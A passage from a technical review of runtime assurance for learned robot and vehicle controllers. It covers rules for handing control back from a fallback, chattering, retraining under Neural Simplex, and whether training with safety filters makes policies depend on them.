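The strictest rule is never to return control to the learned policy within the same run. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the backup controller in the traditional Simplex design stays in charge once it has taken over, and that early versions kept the controller it replaced off until a person re-enabled it. This suited the original purpose of testing new control software, because a program that has just made a dangerous mistake probably still has the same fault a minute later. Novelty can pass,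 however, so a delivery robot that meets ice on one street may be able to drive normally on the next.

Engineers can instead let the policy take control again once the situation passes a stricter version of the alarm's test, a person approves, or the policy has been retrained. For example, Auto GCAS automatically returns control of an F-16 to its pilot after the recovery, while the EU's rules for driverless vehicles require self-checks or an operator's confirmation.

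The choice changes F, the cost of a false alarm, and therefore the probability of trouble at which falling back is worthwhile. Take the losses used earlier, 1,000 for continuing into trouble and 50 for falling back in time, and suppose each second of needless fallback costs 1:

| The policy returns | Length of a needless fallback | F | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a stricter condition holds | 10 seconds | 10 | 1% |
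| When a person clears it | 5 minutes | 300 | 24% |
| At the next run | 15 minutes | 900 | 49% |
| After retraining | 8 hours | 28,800 | 97% |

A monitor that quickly returns control to the learned policy can therefore use a much lower threshold. But a quick return also increases the average loss from a real alarm, from 50 to about 240 if the policy has a 20% chance of going back into the same danger without a timely second alarm.

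The right rule also depends on what caused the alarm. If the cause was a strange street, a low novelty score on the next street is good evidence that the policy can resume. If the cause was a brake leak, a low score based on camera images is no evidence that the brakes work, so somebody should test them before the policy resumes.

### Switching back and forth

The simplest rule returns control to the learned policy as soon as the score drops below the alarm threshold. This works badly when the score hovers near the threshold. The following invented example compares three systems with an alarm threshold of 5. The first returns control as soon as the score falls below 5, the second waits until it falls below 4, and the third waits until it has been below 5 for three steps in a row.

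| Step | Score | One threshold | Return below 4 | Return after three steps below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| 2 | 5.1 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 3 | 4.9 | Policy | Fallback | Fallback |
| 4 | 5.2 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 5 | 4.8 | Policy | Fallback | Fallback |
| 6 | 5.1 | Fallback | Fallback | Fallback |
| 7 | 4.6 | Policy | Fallback | Fallback |
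| 8 | 4.3 | Policy | Fallback | Fallback |
| 9 | 4.1 | Policy | Fallback | Policy |
| 10 | 3.9 | Policy | Policy | Policy |

With one threshold, control switches between the learned policy and the fallback six times in ten steps. Engineers call this chattering. A car would alternately brake and accelerate, which is uncomfortable for passengers and confusing for the driver behind, and neither controller would have time to complete a manoeuvre. Either remedy reduces the six switches to two.

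Separate thresholds for leaving and returning can trap the system in its fallback if the score drifts upwards. If an ageing camera keeps the score above 4 even on ordinary streets, the policy never regains control. A waiting time avoids this, but a score that rises above 5 every few seconds will still cause repeated switching. Designers can combine the two methods. The path-tracking robot described earlier had to stay under its backup for a minimum time, and ThriftyDAgger uses a separate condition for ending a human's intervention.

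Neither remedy stops a slower loop in which the policy repeats its mistake. Suppose a backup controller takes the delivery robot away from an icy street. The score falls, the policy resumes control, and it steers the robot back towards the ice because that is still the shortest route. Limiting how many times the policy can resume automatically would break the loop. After that, a person would have to approve each return to the policy.

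### A waiting time that preserves a proof

Sprague and Ögren (2023), in *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers*, studied how to add a learned controller to a robot without losing a proof that the robot will finish its task. A behaviour tree is a structure, first used in video games, in which a set of conditions determines which controller runs at each moment. They start with a tree whose ordinary controller provably completes the task in a limited time, then add a learned controller and one that reduces risk. The new tree works as follows:

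1. If the task is done, the tree reports success.
2. If time remains on a clock and the risk is acceptable, the learned controller runs.
3. If time remains but the risk is too high, the risk-reducing controller runs.
4. If the time has run out, the ordinary controller finishes the task.

The learned and risk-reducing controllers may alternate, but only until the clock runs out, so the robot still finishes in a limited time.

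To prevent chattering, Sprague and Ögren replace the condition "risk OK" with "risk OK and risk OK for T seconds". They prove that the guarantee still holds. The risk-reducing controller now handles some situations that the learned controller would have handled, but together the two cover the same situations as before.

A timer can implement the condition. At each step of length Δt, it rises by Δt/T if the risk is acceptable and resets to zero otherwise. The learned controller may resume when the timer reaches 1. With T set to 2 seconds and ten steps a second, each acceptable step adds 0.05, so the robot needs 20 in a row.

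The proof assumes that the risk check intervenes before the learned controller can put the robot in a situation the original design would not have led to. It does not cover how well the learned controller performs or how often it runs. If T is too long for the clock, the learned controller may never resume after its first interruption.

### The Neural Simplex Architecture

To keep the policy from repeating a mistake, Phan and colleagues retrain it while the backup is in control. They call a command unrecoverable if it would trigger the usual Simplex switch to the backup.

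The learned policy may take control again under either of two proposed conditions. The first is that a simulation of the next few steps with the policy in control does not trigger another switch to the fallback. The second is that the system is far enough from the states that trigger a switch.

A simulated rover used the distance rule while driving to a target among 12 round obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s and it could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed up to 0.2 metres to stop. It also had to stay 0.2 metres from every obstacle, with another 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its sensors. At top speed, the backup therefore took over if the next command would leave less than 0.41 metres to the nearest obstacle. The policy could resume only with at least 0.81 metres of clearance. The rover needed five control steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, so the backup could not take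 over again for at least four steps.

In this design, a poor return rule wastes time but does not make the system unsafe, because the decision module still checks every command after the policy resumes. A system with only a novelty trigger has no such check, so nothing stops the policy if the detector misses the danger the second time.

Retraining works like this:

1. While the backup controls the system, the policy runs in "shadow mode", proposing commands that nobody carries out.
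2. A simulator calculates what each proposed command would have done one step later.
3. An unrecoverable command receives a large penalty. Other commands receive the usual reward for performance.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with these examples, mixed with examples from its original training.

The retraining never uses the backup's commands as examples, because the policy might learn to imitate the backup and lose its performance advantage. Phan and colleagues found that adding random variation to the proposed commands helped, as did collecting examples while the policy was in control.

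They ran the rover from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps in total, each of which produced one update to the policy. They then tested several versions of the policy without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting positions, ending a run if the policy chose an unrecoverable command:

| Policy | Reached target | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time |
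|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| After about 71,000 retraining updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |
| After 3 million more updates of initial training | 879 | 78 | 43 |

Retraining was far more efficient than extending the initial training, probably because it concentrated on states near the point where control switches. Ordinary training starts from random positions, most of which are far from that point.

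The second main test was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The backup turned the pump off, since a controller can't remove insulin after delivering it. A long pause would also be dangerous, so the learned policy took control again when a simulation of the next ten steps predicted no further switch to the backup.

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained this policy. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In tests without the backup, the original policy chose an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 runs, while the retrained one never did. Its average reward was 2.9 times as high. (The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers.)

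These results show that a policy can learn from the moments when a backup overrides it, at least when its problem is too little training. Novelty is harder to handle because shadow mode needs a simulator that correctly predicts the effects of commands. Both case studies had one. But if a rover's brakes have weakened and the simulator still models them at full strength, retraining will reward commands that would cause a crash. Engineers would also have to recalibrate any novelty monitor after retraining.

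### Does a fallback during training help or spoil the policy?

Engineers can also include the fallback from the start of training. This prevents accidents while the agent learns, but the agent may come to rely on the fallback.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a fallback need not reduce performance in the long run. The result requires a perfect safety filter, which replaces every command that would make a future failure unavoidable and leaves all other commands unchanged. The agent can therefore still do the task in any safe way. If training finds the best policy in the filtered environment, that policy and its filter together perform as well as the best safe policy. The filter must stay in place during operation.

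In two simulated driving tasks, an approximate filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely allowed no violations during training. Policies trained with this filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one, and in one task they also learned faster. An approximate filter that relied only on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than the two comparison methods.

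A policy that performs well with its fallback may perform badly without it. To look for this dependence, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. The agents learned to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, with one of two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO or SAC. The researchers varied the type of runtime assurance and what the agent learned from an intervention, and trained ten agents for each combination. They then tested each agent 100 times with runtime assurance on and 100 times with it off.

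They found that agents sometimes become dependent, and that chance plays a part, since agents with identical training settings could differ. These are the docking results for PPO with a Simplex system that simulated its backup to decide when to switch:

| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with runtime assurance | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
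| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents can depend on runtime assurance even when their success rates don't show it. In a two-dimensional docking task with a different Simplex system, which used a safe set calculated in advance, agents trained without a penalty docked about as often with runtime assurance off (83%) as with it on (85%). But with it off, they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with a penalty broke them on about one step per run and docked 89% of the time.

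Hamilton and colleagues conclude that penalising unsafe behaviour matters more than preventing it during training. Agents trained without runtime assurance but penalised for violations were consistently among the best. If training has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend runtime assurance with a penalty for each intervention. PPO benefited more from runtime assurance than SAC did, and SAC rarely learned to dock.

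The worst approach for PPO was to record the corrected command as if the agent had chosen it. An agent that sees only the corrected command never learns that its own choice was dangerous. Pendulum agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for an average of only 65 of 200 steps without runtime assurance, and the agents in the two-dimensional docking test just described never docked. Phan and colleagues found the same problem with two other algorithms. Policies that learned from the backup's commands chose an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while policies penalized for their own unrecoverable commands never did.

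Oh and colleagues' proof assumes the filter stays in operation, while Hamilton and colleagues' experiments test what happens without it. Designers who will always keep the fallback can tolerate some dependence on it. *FAITH* (2026) takes this approach and includes no safety term in the policy's reward. But novelty can disable the fallback as well as the policy, and an agent that can stay safe by itself then has a better chance. A dependent agent may also rely on the fallback most of the time. In one of Haroon and colleagues' comparisons, a policy that could choose its commands but not how long to hold them triggered the fallback on 80.6% of steps.

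Adding a fallback only after training can make an agent worse at its task. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to play a game in which each tries to cross the other's line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Robots that trained and played with a safety filter won 76.5% of their games and stayed safe in 90.0%. When the researchers added the same filter to robots that had trained without one, the share of safe games rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, but win rates changed by at most 7.4 points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, the filter reduced the win rate of the best of these robots from 68.1% to 46.0%. The researchers explain that such robots repeatedly propose unsafe moves, so the filter keeps interrupting them.

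Training with a filter can reduce these interruptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained an agent to control a drifting car. The filter made large corrections early in training and smaller ones later.

All these fallbacks responded to predicted danger. A novelty trigger is harder to include in training, because a situation the agent meets often enough to learn from is no longer novel.

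### Adapting instead of falling back

An agent that could adjust to a new situation might not need to fall back for long. Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tested this with a simulated two-legged walker controlled from camera images. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning and planned the walker's movements with a learned model. Zhao then made the walker's torso three or five times as heavy.

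A simple detector separated familiar from changed conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.99, even for torso weights that Zhao had not used to set it up. But its output doesn't specify how the walker should move its legs differently. Penalising unfamiliar plans did not help, because the planner had no better plan to choose. Retraining the whole controller on the heavier torso lowered its score in familiar conditions by 20 to 50 points, and applying a single correction everywhere lowered it by 410 points.

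Zhao's solution leaves the original controller unchanged and adds a small "expert" network for each known change. When the detector recognises a heavier torso, the matching expert adds a correction to each of the controller's actions. The experts add nothing in familiar conditions. The heavier-torso expert learns by comparing actions from more and less successful attempts with that torso.

In 30 paired tests per condition, the corrections raised the average score by 5 to 8 points, with no significant change in familiar conditions. They also worked without retraining in a second set of tests. The improvement is statistically clear but too small to remove the need for a fallback when the walker has a heavy torso. The score rose from about 26 to between 32 and 34, whereas the walker scored over 930 when Zhao changed the friction or damping instead.

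The method also failed when the motors were weakened, a fault similar to the car's weak brakes. With the motors' gearing reduced to 30%, the correction lowered the average score by 17 points, though the result was only marginally significant. The original controller sometimes coped with the weak motors and sometimes failed completely, so Zhao suspects the comparisons between attempts mostly reflected luck. The expert had predicted the better action 78% of the time in training, so its training accuracy was a poor guide to whether it was safe to use.

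Each expert also needs examples of the changed condition before it can help. In a simulator, the walker can fall as often as needed to produce these examples, but a physical robot needs a fallback to get through its first encounters with the change safely. If no expert has trained on a change, the detector can raise an alarm but can't reliably choose a correction. Eight methods for telling new changes from known ones had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.
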